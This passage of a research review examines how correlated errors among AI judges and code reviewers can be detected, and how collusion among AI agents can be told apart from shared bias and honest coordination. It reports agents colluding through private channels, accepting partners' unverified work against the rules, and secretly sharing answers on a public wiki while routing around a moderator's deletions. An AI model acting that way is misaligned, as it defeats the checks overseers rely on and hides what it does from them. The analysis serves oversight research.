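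Some of the consistency came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same answer across the different orders on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. If a model favors an option because of its position, asking it fifty times with the same layout would repeat that bias fifty times. An overseer could reduce this problem by varying the order of the options, but a model with a misconception about the science would still give the same wrong answer.

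On 28% of the questions, every tester found that GPT-4.1 repeated a wrong answer with high consistency. The testers wrote their own prompts, so rewording a question does not reliably correct these errors.

### Does mixing model families help?

Choosing judges from different developers is an obvious remedy, and in every comparison in the table, errors are less correlated between model families than within them, though the difference is never large. Gorbett and colleagues measured this difference with two kinds of probe on models' internal activations.

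| Source and data | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mix of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The highest correlation in Kohli's panel, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. A smaller panel with only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the 2.1 expected from seven judges with the full panel's average correlation. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Likewise, when Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

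Gorbett and colleagues argue that a lower correlation helps very little. Across 498 comparisons of 15 open-weight models, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims with mass-mean probes when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With logistic probes, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

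Part of this result comes from which models were sampled. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, mixing families lowered false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and left it at 8.4% with the other. Among pairs of similarly sized models, mixing families had no clear benefit with either kind of probe, though only 72 comparisons remained.

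The arithmetic for the two code reviewers shows why. If each misses 20% of the 100 flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, about 9.8 flaws get past both. Replacing one with an equally good reviewer from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the number of flaws missed by both to 8.2. But if the replacement misses 25% of flaws, that number is 9.5, and most of the gain is lost. A replacement from the original family that misses only 15% would help about as much as the lower correlation.

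Other evidence suggests that developers' names are simply a poor guide to which models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to infer from models' writing how differently they produce it. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined, the distance between them is

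(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Responses that share structure compress well together, so the distance between them is low. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters in the same responses and removed the part of the distance they could predict from the shuffled text. The remaining distance reflects differences in how the text is organised.

Models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks in the study, after controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average partial correlation was a modest −0.22, and it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better controls for meaning. But the measure requires no labels and no questions from the target task, so an overseer could compute it before choosing a panel of models.

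Tieman and Markou used it to select five-model panels from about 500,000 possible combinations. A majority vote of the selected panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of equal accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar reduction of about a tenth, from 9.8% to 8.9%, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether a benefit of that size is worth having. An overseer who can choose between equally accurate judges loses nothing by taking it. The models in Chen's study were not equally accurate, and on hard questions a majority vote of three was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three.

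### How much of the correlation is real?

All these studies count an error whenever a model contradicts the answer key. If the key is wrong, judges that correctly reject it seem to share a mistake. The resulting rise in measured error correlation is small for poor judges but large for good ones. The table shows the correlation a researcher would measure between two judges whose errors are actually independent if 2% of the labels in a pass-or-flag test were wrong.

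| Each judge's true error rate | Measured error correlation |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.48 |

Better models could therefore appear to make increasingly similar mistakes even if they did not, because wrong labels make up a larger share of their remaining errors. This may explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues found. It also weakens the RewardBench result, where the nine judges were accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.44. If two judges each contradicted the key on 8% of items, wrong labels on about 4% of items would be enough to produce that correlation.

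Contested labels are a bigger concern on MNLI. Only 179 of Kohli's 1,000 items had a label that at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on. On the others, more than a fifth of annotators rejected the label treated as correct, and if all nine models chose the second most popular answer, all nine would be marked wrong. But even on the 179 clearer items, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes, so contested labels do not explain most of the correlation.

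Questions that every model gets wrong are the most suspect, because the question or its answer key may be flawed. Of the five questions that all 15 models got wrong in their study, Manrique and colleagues judged one ambiguous and found that another depended on contested doctrine and a third on a document the models had not received. Ding also found some questions that appeared to be mislabelled among the confident errors. A few flawed questions could noticeably change Chen's estimate, because it is based on only 17 joint failures.

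Models still share errors when labels are cleaner. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the dataset with the least label noise consists of simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, and models' errors on it had a correlation of 0.28. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) avoided human labels by using 568 forecasting questions that real events had settled, and found an average correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

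That figure exaggerates the problem in a different way. A forecasting error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who give every coin toss a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors, although neither could do better. Unpredictable outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because human forecasters had about half the mean squared error of the best model on the same questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

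Item difficulty is harder to separate from shared bias. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that people found about equally divisive, which removed any other connection between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. By the formula for effective votes, that would give the panel about six votes instead of two, so difficulty as people experience it explains little of the correlation.

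An item can be easy for people and hard for language models. Dividing the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three doubled the share of the MNLI shortfall that difficulty explained, but only to 13.5%. A researcher could instead define difficulty as the share of models that fail on an item, but this measure would also include the models' shared bias. Eckhardt and Lee's equation does not separate difficulty from shared bias, since θ is high for some flaws and low for others, whatever the reason. The reason matters to an overseer who wants to fix the problem, but not to one who only wants to know how many bugs get past both reviewers.

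Multiple-choice questions can hide mistakes that models share, because when many models choose from a few options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Out of 130 GPQA Diamond questions with four options, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked the models to write their own answers, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Five AI judges graded the written answers, and they may have shared errors of their own. But Chen also found shared failures on programming problems graded by tests, where all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

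A code reviewer that can only pass or flag a change has an even better chance of being right by luck. If it flags a flawed change because of a bug that does not exist, a study that looks only at verdicts will count the flaw as caught. But a developer who looks for the reported bug, finds nothing and merges the change will still ship the flaw.

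## Whether broken independence can be detected from the votes

The Dawid-Skene model's main assumption is that the judges are conditionally independent. The usual way to check this is to fit the model, calculate how often each pattern of votes should occur under it, and compare these expected counts with the actual ones. A large mismatch means that something in the model is wrong, and the usual suspicion is that the judges are dependent.

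### How many judges the check needs

The votes of J judges give 2ᴶ − 1 independent pattern frequencies, and the model has 2J + 1 unknowns. The difference, called the degrees of freedom, is the information left over for testing the model.

| Judges | Independent frequencies | Unknowns | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

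With three judges, the votes can't show whether the judges' errors are independent, because a model that assumes independence can fit the votes exactly. When two of three code reviewers tended to miss the same flaws, the model estimated their catch rate at 91% instead of 80% and still matched the votes perfectly.

The votes of three judges can occasionally reveal that their errors are not independent. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) solves the three-judge equations exactly and lists the ways the solution can fail. There may be no solution, or the estimated rates may be complex numbers or lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Any of these failures proves that the judges' errors on the test were not independent. Sensible-looking estimates don't prove independence, however, as the 91% shows. If one judge is nearly useless, even a slight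 correlation between the other two can badly distort the estimates.

### Measuring the mismatch

Suppose 10% of code changes are flawed, and the team's four reviewers each miss 20% of flawed changes and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. The errors of reviewers 1 and 2 on flawed changes have a correlation of 0.5, and all other errors are independent. If the vote counts for 1,000 changes match their expected values, fitting the independence model gives estimates of 9.1% for the share of changes that are flawed, 88% for the share of flawed changes that reviewers 1 and 2 each catch, and 80% for reviewers 3 and 4.

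Two statistics measure the overall fit. If O is the observed count of a pattern and E is the count the model predicts, they are

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E and G² = 2 Σ O log(O/E),

summed over all 16 patterns. With six degrees of freedom, either statistic should exceed about 12.6 only 5% of the time if the model is right.

Most of the mismatch comes from one pattern, in which reviewers 3 and 4 flag a change that reviewers 1 and 2 accept. This happens 9.71 times, but the model predicts 3.53, which adds (9.71 − 3.53)² / 3.53 = 10.8 to χ². The other 15 patterns add 1.4, for a total of 12.3. G² is 8.8. Both are below the threshold, although the correlation is strong. Sampling noise would add about 6 on average, so with 1,000 real changes G² would detect the problem slightly more than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,550 changes.

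Researchers often use residual correlations to find out which judges are related. A residual correlation is the observed correlation between two judges' verdicts minus the correlation the fitted model predicts. Reviewers 1 and 2 each flag 12.5% of changes and both flag 7.425%, so their observed correlation is (0.07425 − 0.125²) / (0.125 × 0.875) = 0.536. The model predicts 0.522.

| Reviewers | Observed correlation | Predicted correlation | Residual |
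|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (related) | 0.536 | 0.522 | 0.014 |
| 3 and 4 (unrelated) | 0.463 | 0.419 | 0.044 |
| Any other pair | 0.463 | 0.468 | −0.005 |

Reviewers 3 and 4 have the largest residual even though their errors are independent, so an overseer looking for a suspicious pair would pick the wrong one.

### Why the check blames the wrong pair

This is the normal result, as Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) found in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They simulated four medical tests for a disease, with a correlation between tests 1 and 2 among people with the disease. They varied the sample size (500, 2,000 or 5,000 people), the prevalence (20% or 50%), the correlation (0.5 or 0.9) and the accuracy of each test, which gave 504 settings. They generated 1,000 datasets for each setting and fitted the independence model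 to each dataset. They excluded the roughly 6% of fits that failed to converge.

| Share of fitted models | Residual correlations | G² | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check finds some misfit | 74.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Check flags tests 1 and 2 (related) | 12.1% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Check flags tests 3 and 4 (unrelated) | 64.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

The first row uses G² and χ² for the whole table of results, and the other two rows use versions calculated for each pair. A check could flag more than one pair.

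More data did not solve the problem. Increasing the sample from 500 people to 5,000 raised how often the residual correlation check flagged the related pair from 7% to 17%, but it also raised the rate for the unrelated pair from 47% to 80%. The check was less likely to flag tests 1 and 2 when the correlation between them was stronger.

Meanwhile, the model overestimated the sensitivity of the related tests (the share of infected people they detect) by a median of 0.094, and by about 0.4 in some datasets. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time, and about 5% with 5,000 people.

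The independence model can explain a high rate of agreement only by high accuracy. In one of the settings, all four tests were 90% accurate. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people because they were correlated, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The fitted model overestimated the accuracy of tests 1 and 2, which brought their predicted agreement to 86%. To fit the remaining votes, it underestimated the accuracy of tests 3 and 4. It therefore predicted that tests 3 and 4 would agree on only 79% of people, which made their actual 82% look too high.

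The same thing happens with the code reviewers. Of the 9.71 changes that only reviewers 3 and 4 flag, 7.68 are flaws that reviewers 1 and 2 both missed. The model overestimates the accuracy of reviewers 1 and 2, assigns each of these changes only a 23% chance of being flawed, and treats most of the flags as false alarms that reviewers 3 and 4 happened to share.

The checks did work in some settings. When tests 3 and 4 were 90% accurate and tests 1 and 2 only 60%, residual correlations flagged the related pair every time and never flagged any other pair. But the model's estimates were already unbiased in that setting, so the overseer would have had little need for the check.

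#### Two explanations for the same votes

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones suggest adding dependence terms to the model one at a time and keeping those that improve the fit. With the four code reviewers, however, two quite different terms improve it equally, because either one lets the model reproduce the expected votes exactly:

| | Reviewers 1 and 2 share misses (true) | Reviewers 3 and 4 share false flags |
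|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 8.8% |
| Error correlation within the pair | 0.5, on flawed changes | 0.13, on sound changes |
| Catch rate of reviewers 1 and 2 | 80% | 91% |
| False-flag rate of reviewers 3 and 4 | 5% | 6% |
| Flaws that reviewers 1 and 2 both accept | 12 | 0.76 |
| χ² for 1,000 changes | 0 | 0 |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for every pattern of votes, so the overseer could not tell them apart from the votes, no matter how many changes were reviewed. But the number of flaws that reviewers 1 and 2 both accept differs by a factor of about 16 between the two explanations. The overseer needs some other reason to prefer one of them, such as knowing that reviewers 1 and 2 are versions of the same model.

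### What carries over to AI judges

The same arithmetic applies to diagnostic tests and code reviewers, because both give a yes-or-no verdict about a hidden truth. Broken independence may be harder to detect among AI judges than in the medical simulations, because the judges' errors can be less correlated. The correlation in those simulations was never below 0.5, while *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found error correlations between pairs of judges ranging from 0.16 to 0.60.

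The pattern of dependence also differs, because the simulations had one related pair and two independent tests, whereas all nine judges in that panel were correlated with one another. An error that the whole panel shares, such as missing a type of security hole that no judge can recognise, can leave no mismatch.

Partly shared errors can also mislead an overseer about how many classes there are. *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* warns that ignoring dependence can make the data appear to contain extra classes. A model fitted to code-review votes might have a third class between "sound" and "flawed", but the votes would not show whether it consisted of subtle bugs or of sound code that looks odd.

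An overseer can easily run an AI judge many times on the same item, which is an advantage over medical tests. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) uses repeated runs to separate two sources of correlation. It takes eight measurements of each prompt 100 times and calculates their correlations both within each prompt and across prompts. Shared difficulty raises only the correlation across prompts. A correlation within a prompt means the measurements vary together from run to run, which difficulty cannot explain. But this method would not expose a shared blind spot. If two reviewers miss the same bug on all 100 runs, their verdicts never vary, and the blind spot looks like difficulty.

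Textbook thresholds for a residual correlation are unreliable when some patterns of votes are rare, so overseers can simulate the threshold instead. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for AI verdicts on pairs of grading criteria. It generates verdicts from a model in which independence holds, analyses them as it does the real ones, and sets the threshold so that 5% of simulated pairs exceed it. This controls the rate of false alarms under independence, but a real dependence between two judges can still show up as a residual correlation between two others.

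### Building dependence into the model

An overseer can decide in advance which judges are likely to be related, instead of searching the votes for them. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) groups judges by model family. It models a judge's score as the sum of the true quality, an error common to all judges, an error common to the judge's family, and the judge's own error. The covariance between judges from different families comes only from the true quality and the error common to all judges. Subtracting it from the covariance between judges from the same family therefore leaves the variance of the family error.

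This works for the four code reviewers. The covariance between reviewers 1 and 2 is 0.0586, and for every other pair it is 0.0506. The difference of 0.008 comes from the misses that reviewers 1 and 2 share (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.16). In simulations with six judges from three families and 4,000 items, Sunkavalli's test detected family errors in every dataset that had them and gave a false alarm in 4 of the 100 datasets that did not.

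The subtraction assumes that all the judges respond equally to quality. If reviewers 1 and 2 were simply better than the others, their covariance would also be higher. Sunkavalli checked for unequal covariances in two real panels, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, and neither panel fitted the model. The method also can't detect an error that every family shares, such as one caused by a common prompt template.

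#### Log-linear models

A log-linear model has the same form as the Ising model of Balasubramanian and colleagues. For each kind of item, it has a separate term for each pair of judges whose votes may be related. Four judges form six pairs, so allowing every pair to be related on flawed items alone uses up all six degrees of freedom. Allowing this on sound items too would take 12.

Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that these models gave much less biased estimates than the independence model when the researchers specified the related pairs correctly. They also tried including every pair, with statistical penalties that shrink weak terms towards zero, and counted how often the model identified the truly related pairs among 2,000 simulated people:

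| Which tests were related | Related pairs identified |
|---|---|
| One pair of four tests | 100% |
| Two separate pairs of four tests | 52–56% |
| Four of five tests, in infected people only | 46–54% |
| Four of five tests, in infected and healthy people | 13–15% |

The case in the last row is the closest to a panel of AI judges, in which nearly every pair may be related on both kinds of item. With 5,000 people, only 43–59% of the models for that case converged.

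With only three judges, adding dependence terms to the model leaves more unknowns than independent vote frequencies. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) estimates the tests' accuracy with the dependence held fixed, then updates the dependence, and repeats. This produces an answer, but it needs suitable starting values, which must supply some of the information missing from the votes.

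#### Random-effect models

Keddie and colleagues use a different kind of model, in which each patient has a hidden trait that makes several tests more or less likely to succeed. In terms of code review, the chance that judge j catches flaw i is

1 / (1 + exp(−(αⱼ + βⱼsᵢ))),

where sᵢ describes how easy the flaw is to find and βⱼ sets how much that matters to judge j. If the median chance is 65% and βⱼ is 1, the chance lies between 48% and 78% for the middle half of the flaws.

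A model with one hidden trait suits judges that all struggle with the same items. But Okkaoglu and colleagues point out that one trait cannot describe two separate pairs of related tests, and that adding traits makes the model harder to fit. A hidden-trait model took 51 minutes to fit to one of their datasets, compared with 1.3 seconds for the log-linear model with the correct pairs.

### A sensitivity analysis for the two reviewers

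An overseer with only two reviewers can't fit any of these models without outside information. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* proves that if dependence is unrestricted, any method that always produces a valid 95% confidence interval for the prevalence from the votes must give the useless answer "0% to 100%" at least 90% of the time.

The overseer can still assume a range of correlations and see how much the conclusions change. Suppose that, out of 1,000 changes, the reviewers both flag 74, disagree on 102 and both accept 824, as expected with a correlation of 0.5 on flawed changes. Assume also that they are equally good and that their false flags are independent. For each combination of prevalence and correlation, we can then solve for the error rates that would produce these votes, and calculate how many flaws both reviewers accept:

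| Assumed correlation on flawed changes | 8% flawed | 10% flawed | 15% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 12 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 19 | 59 |

Every cell fits the votes equally well. The number of flaws that get through depends at least as much on the prevalence as on the correlation. Independent reviewers would let more flaws through at a prevalence of 15% than reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would at 10%. Under these assumptions, the prevalence can't be below about 7%, because there would be too few flaws to explain the 74 changes that both reviewers flag.

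Knowledge about the reviewers can rule out parts of the table. Each reviewer flags 12.5% of changes, so if each catches at least 75% of flaws, the prevalence can be at most 12.5% / 0.75 = 16.7%. This limit, from *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, holds for any kind of dependence. Under the table's additional assumptions, the 75% figure also rules out the entire 15% column, where the reviewers catch only 54–70% of flaws.

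If the overseer also knew that 10% of changes were flawed, and took the range of 0.16 to 0.60 from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, it would estimate that both reviewers accept the same 5 to 15 flaws. The range is only a rough guide because it comes from a different task and covers all items, not just flawed ones.

How precise such an answer needs to be depends on how many missed flaws a team can tolerate. A team that could tolerate 20 per 1,000 changes could merge everything both reviewers accept without knowing the correlation, because no figure in the 8% and 10% columns exceeds 19. If it could tolerate only five, it would need much more precise estimates of both the prevalence and the correlation.

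## Telling collusion from shared bias and honest coordination

Even if a team knew exactly how many flaws its two reviewers both accept, it would still need to know why. If the reviewers share a blind spot, the team should replace one of them. If they are colluding, it should stop trusting both. If they discuss their reviews because the team told them to, changing the instructions may be enough.

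The votes can't settle this. When the reviewers' errors on flawed changes have a correlation of 0.5, they both accept 12 of the 100 flawed changes, disagree on 16 and both flag 72. All three causes can produce those numbers. (For simplicity, assume that each affects only the flawed changes.)

| Cause | What happens on the 100 flawed changes | Both accept | Disagree | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
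| Shared bias | Neither reviewer can recognise 11 of the flaws, and each independently misses 10% of the other 89 | 12 | 16 | 72 |
| Collusion | The reviewers have agreed to pass 11 of the flawed changes, and each independently misses 10% of the other 89 | 12 | 16 | 72 |
| Honest coordination | On 50 changes, one reviewer openly adopts the other's verdict. They review the other 50 independently, and each misses 20% | 12 | 16 | 72 |

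Shared bias and collusion give the same total, 11 + 89 × 0.1², or about 12. They differ only in why the reviewers pass the same 11 changes.

An experiment can show whether the agents influence each other, as they do in honest coordination and collusion but not in shared bias. Telling collusion from honest coordination also requires knowing what goal the agents are serving, so an overseer usually has to look at their messages, their instructions or who gains from the result.

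### Separating the reviewers

Examiners and economists have to look for copying and bid rigging in records of what already happened, but an overseer of AI judges can run the same reviews again under different conditions. Suppose the team repeats all 1,000 reviews with each reviewer alone, with no messages and no memory of earlier work. If any deal lapses when the reviewers can't communicate, the expected results are:

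| | Both flag | Disagree | Flaws both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers together, whatever the cause | 74 | 102 | 12 |
| Apart, if the cause was shared bias | 74 | 102 | 12 |
| Apart, if it was honest coordination | 66 | 118 | 4 |
| Apart, if it was collusion | 83 | 104 | 1 |

The overseer can see the "both flag" and "disagree" columns without an answer key, so the comparison adds information that a single set of votes lacks. An increase in joint flags after the reviewers are separated would be especially suspicious, because it would mean that they can recognise flaws they had been passing together. It would not prove collusion, because one reviewer could have honestly talked the other out of a correct flag in an open discussion.

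In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment, adding a private channel between two agents in each team. The teams worked on shared tasks such as dividing up software tickets or scheduling patients across hospitals, and nothing in the two agents' instructions encouraged them to misuse the channel.

The study measures collusion in agents' actions using regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. With the private channel, this advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models. A judge also scored the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and its score rose by a point or more for only two models. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this difference between actions and messages as hidden collusion.

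The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise in about half the models by chance, and in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models. This is stronger evidence, because a count that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that a private channel gives agents extra room to communicate as well as secrecy. Two agents that plan better because they can exchange more messages may just be coordinating honestly. Giving other pairs an equally large public channel would help separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

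Messages can also make agents look more collusive than they are. In cases the study calls "collusion on paper", agents planned to collude but then often chose ordinary actions.

### Changing partners

Another experiment is to replace one of the agents. If two reviewers have a deal, the replacement should not be part of it. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion* with pairs of agents that check each other's work.

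Each agent examines a Python function, and its partner then accepts or rejects that work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but logs have at least 2,000 characters and messages can have only 200, so every acceptance breaks the rules. However, agents earn points for a correct verdict on their partner's work, which usually favours accepting. New agents reject at first, but many pairs eventually start to accept each other's work. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept.

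For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs after their second mutual acceptance, then resumed each history with one thing changed.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Both accept, after a notice that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Both accept, reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
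| One agent replaced, reward stopped: old agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent ended mutual acceptance, but the remaining agent kept accepting work it had not verified. An overseer who tracked only how often both agents accept would think the replacement had solved the problem.

After one agent was replaced, mutual acceptance often returned if the reward continued. Within five episodes, it returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one old agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs with one old agent and 4 of 15 with two new ones. DeepSeek pairs always returned to it, with or without an old agent. When the newcomer was a different model, the pattern still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

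An unexplained penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance had no significant effect. When an audit message also named the violation, mutual acceptance fell to 19% for GPT-6-Luna but stayed above 80% for the other two models.

Some of this behaviour may not be collusion in the sense of a coordinated plan. The GPT-6-Luna pairs never made an explicit agreement, and each agent could have learned from the rewards that a summary was good enough. Cahyono describes the result as a belief that does not depend on the partner, which sounds more like a shared bias. But deleting the pairs' past messages ended the behaviour in GPT-6-Luna, so those messages mattered too. Agents can evidently develop a habit by interacting and keep it after they are separated.

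Despite this habit, the agents had been able to recognise bad work all along. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, agents with a history of mutual acceptance read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. An overseer who uses separation as a test should therefore also wipe the agents' memories and check whether the rules can be followed at all.

### Teams that check less

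Agents can also let flaws through because each leaves the checking to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required catching at least 95% of cases and staying within a cost limit, but no program could do both.

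With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. All the agents had the same goal, and nobody had told any of them to undermine it.

The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation than collusion. A manager agent divided the work among eight coders, and the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they noticed it. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less in a second task, a news recommender, where they consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

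The coders in these teams could not message one another, so conversation did not cause the lapse. Adding a group chat narrowed the gap on the sepsis task for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. So an overseer who cut off communication because they suspected collusion could make such a team less safe. The most reliable remedy was making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and giving everyone a written safety specification.

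This complicates the separation experiment. If two code reviewers each relied on the other to look for difficult bugs, both would check more carefully when alone, and joint flags would rise as they would after a deal to collude broke down. The reviewers' messages and working notes might distinguish the two cases, because a reviewer that never ran the tests has not conspired to hide their results.

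### The wiki incident

In one well-documented case, reading the agents' messages is enough to distinguish between these explanations. In September 2026, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models had used a small German wiki to share answers to timed research questions. The agents posted about 18,000 times in six weeks, under more than 3,700 names, while a volunteer moderator tried to delete the posts by hand.

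Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident and called it misalignment. When the moderator started deleting pages, one agent directed the others to a backup page. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered.

The investigators define collusion as agents working together for an advantage that their developers did not intend them to have. The posts meet both parts of this definition, because the agents passed one another answers, which OpenAI had not intended. Similar answers alone would not have shown collusion, since copies of one model often give the same answer independently.

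Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tried to measure the coordination statistically, using the timing of the agents' edits. The main tool was a permutation test, which checks whether a pattern would be unusual if the names attached to the edits were random:

1. Choose a number that coordination should affect, such as how often an edit by one agent comes right after an edit by another on the same page.
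2. Calculate it for the real data.
3. Shuffle the agents' names among the edits and calculate it again. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of results, counting the real one, that are at least as extreme as the real one. This is the p-value.

Suppose agent A makes three edits to a page and agent B then makes three more (AAABBB). Only one of the five pairs of neighbouring edits involves both agents. If we shuffled the names at random, an average of three pairs would. Across ten such pages, one agent would follow the other 10 times, compared with about 30 in the shuffled data, because the agents work in separate sessions instead of taking turns.

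Now suppose an analyst keeps only the neighbouring pairs that involve two different agents, which leaves one pair per page, and then tests whether these ten pairs involve different agents unusually often. All ten do, because the analyst selected them that way. After shuffling, each pair has a 60% chance of involving different agents, so all ten would do so in 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of shuffles. The analyst would conclude that there is strong evidence of coordination (p ≈ 0.006), even though the agents never took turns.

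Murtuza's first analysis made this mistake on a much larger scale. It counted 2,286,667 pairs of edits, and all 2,286,667 involved different agents. The resulting p-value was 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles. Almost any set of edits would have produced it. Murtuza noticed the error because the two totals were identical.

The corrected test selected pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours, regardless of who made them. It covered 606 agents with at least five edits each. Different agents made the two edits in 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.55%), significantly less often than in the shuffled data (p ≈ 0.001). The timing therefore showed agents returning to their own pages rather than coordination between agents. The difference from the shuffled data was in the same direction when Murtuza raised or lowered the minimum number of edits.

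The test could hardly have detected coordination, so its result does not mean that the agents failed to coordinate. If 606 agents are about equally active, two edits chosen at random come from different agents about 99.8% of the time. Even perfect coordination could raise that figure by only 0.2 percentage points, while a few long editing sessions could easily lower it. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power.

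The text of the posts was far more informative. Murtuza classified 4,320 edits, 31.6% of the total, as messages between agents, based on features such as the word "relay", requests for a status update and signatures. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33. The agents used words specific to their task, so an overseer who searches for obvious words could miss nearly all of their messages.

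Some behaviour on the wiki remains ambiguous even with the full record. Agents using 53 different names restored content that the moderator had deleted. They might have agreed to do this, or each might have tried again independently after finding its work gone. Murtuza does not treat the restorations as a sign of collusion.

#### Permutation tests on votes

The two code reviewers show another way a permutation test can mislead. When their errors are independent, they flag about 66 of the same changes. If an overseer shuffled one reviewer's verdicts among the 1,000 changes, they would have about 16 flagged changes in common, and almost never more than 30. The test would give its smallest possible p-value even if both reviewers were honest and had simply found the same bugs.

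Shuffling verdicts separately among the flawed changes and among the sound ones would fix this, because the expected number of joint flags would then match the actual number, 66. But the overseer would need to know which changes are flawed to do this.

### What collusion monitors detect

The wiki was public. Redwood Research describes a separate incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and investigators of that incident could read the agents' reasoning. Overseers will not always have such evidence. In one set of simulations that Rose and colleagues examined, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

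Some researchers therefore try to detect collusion with probes on the agents' activations. In published tests, these probes have separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) investigated what the probes were detecting.

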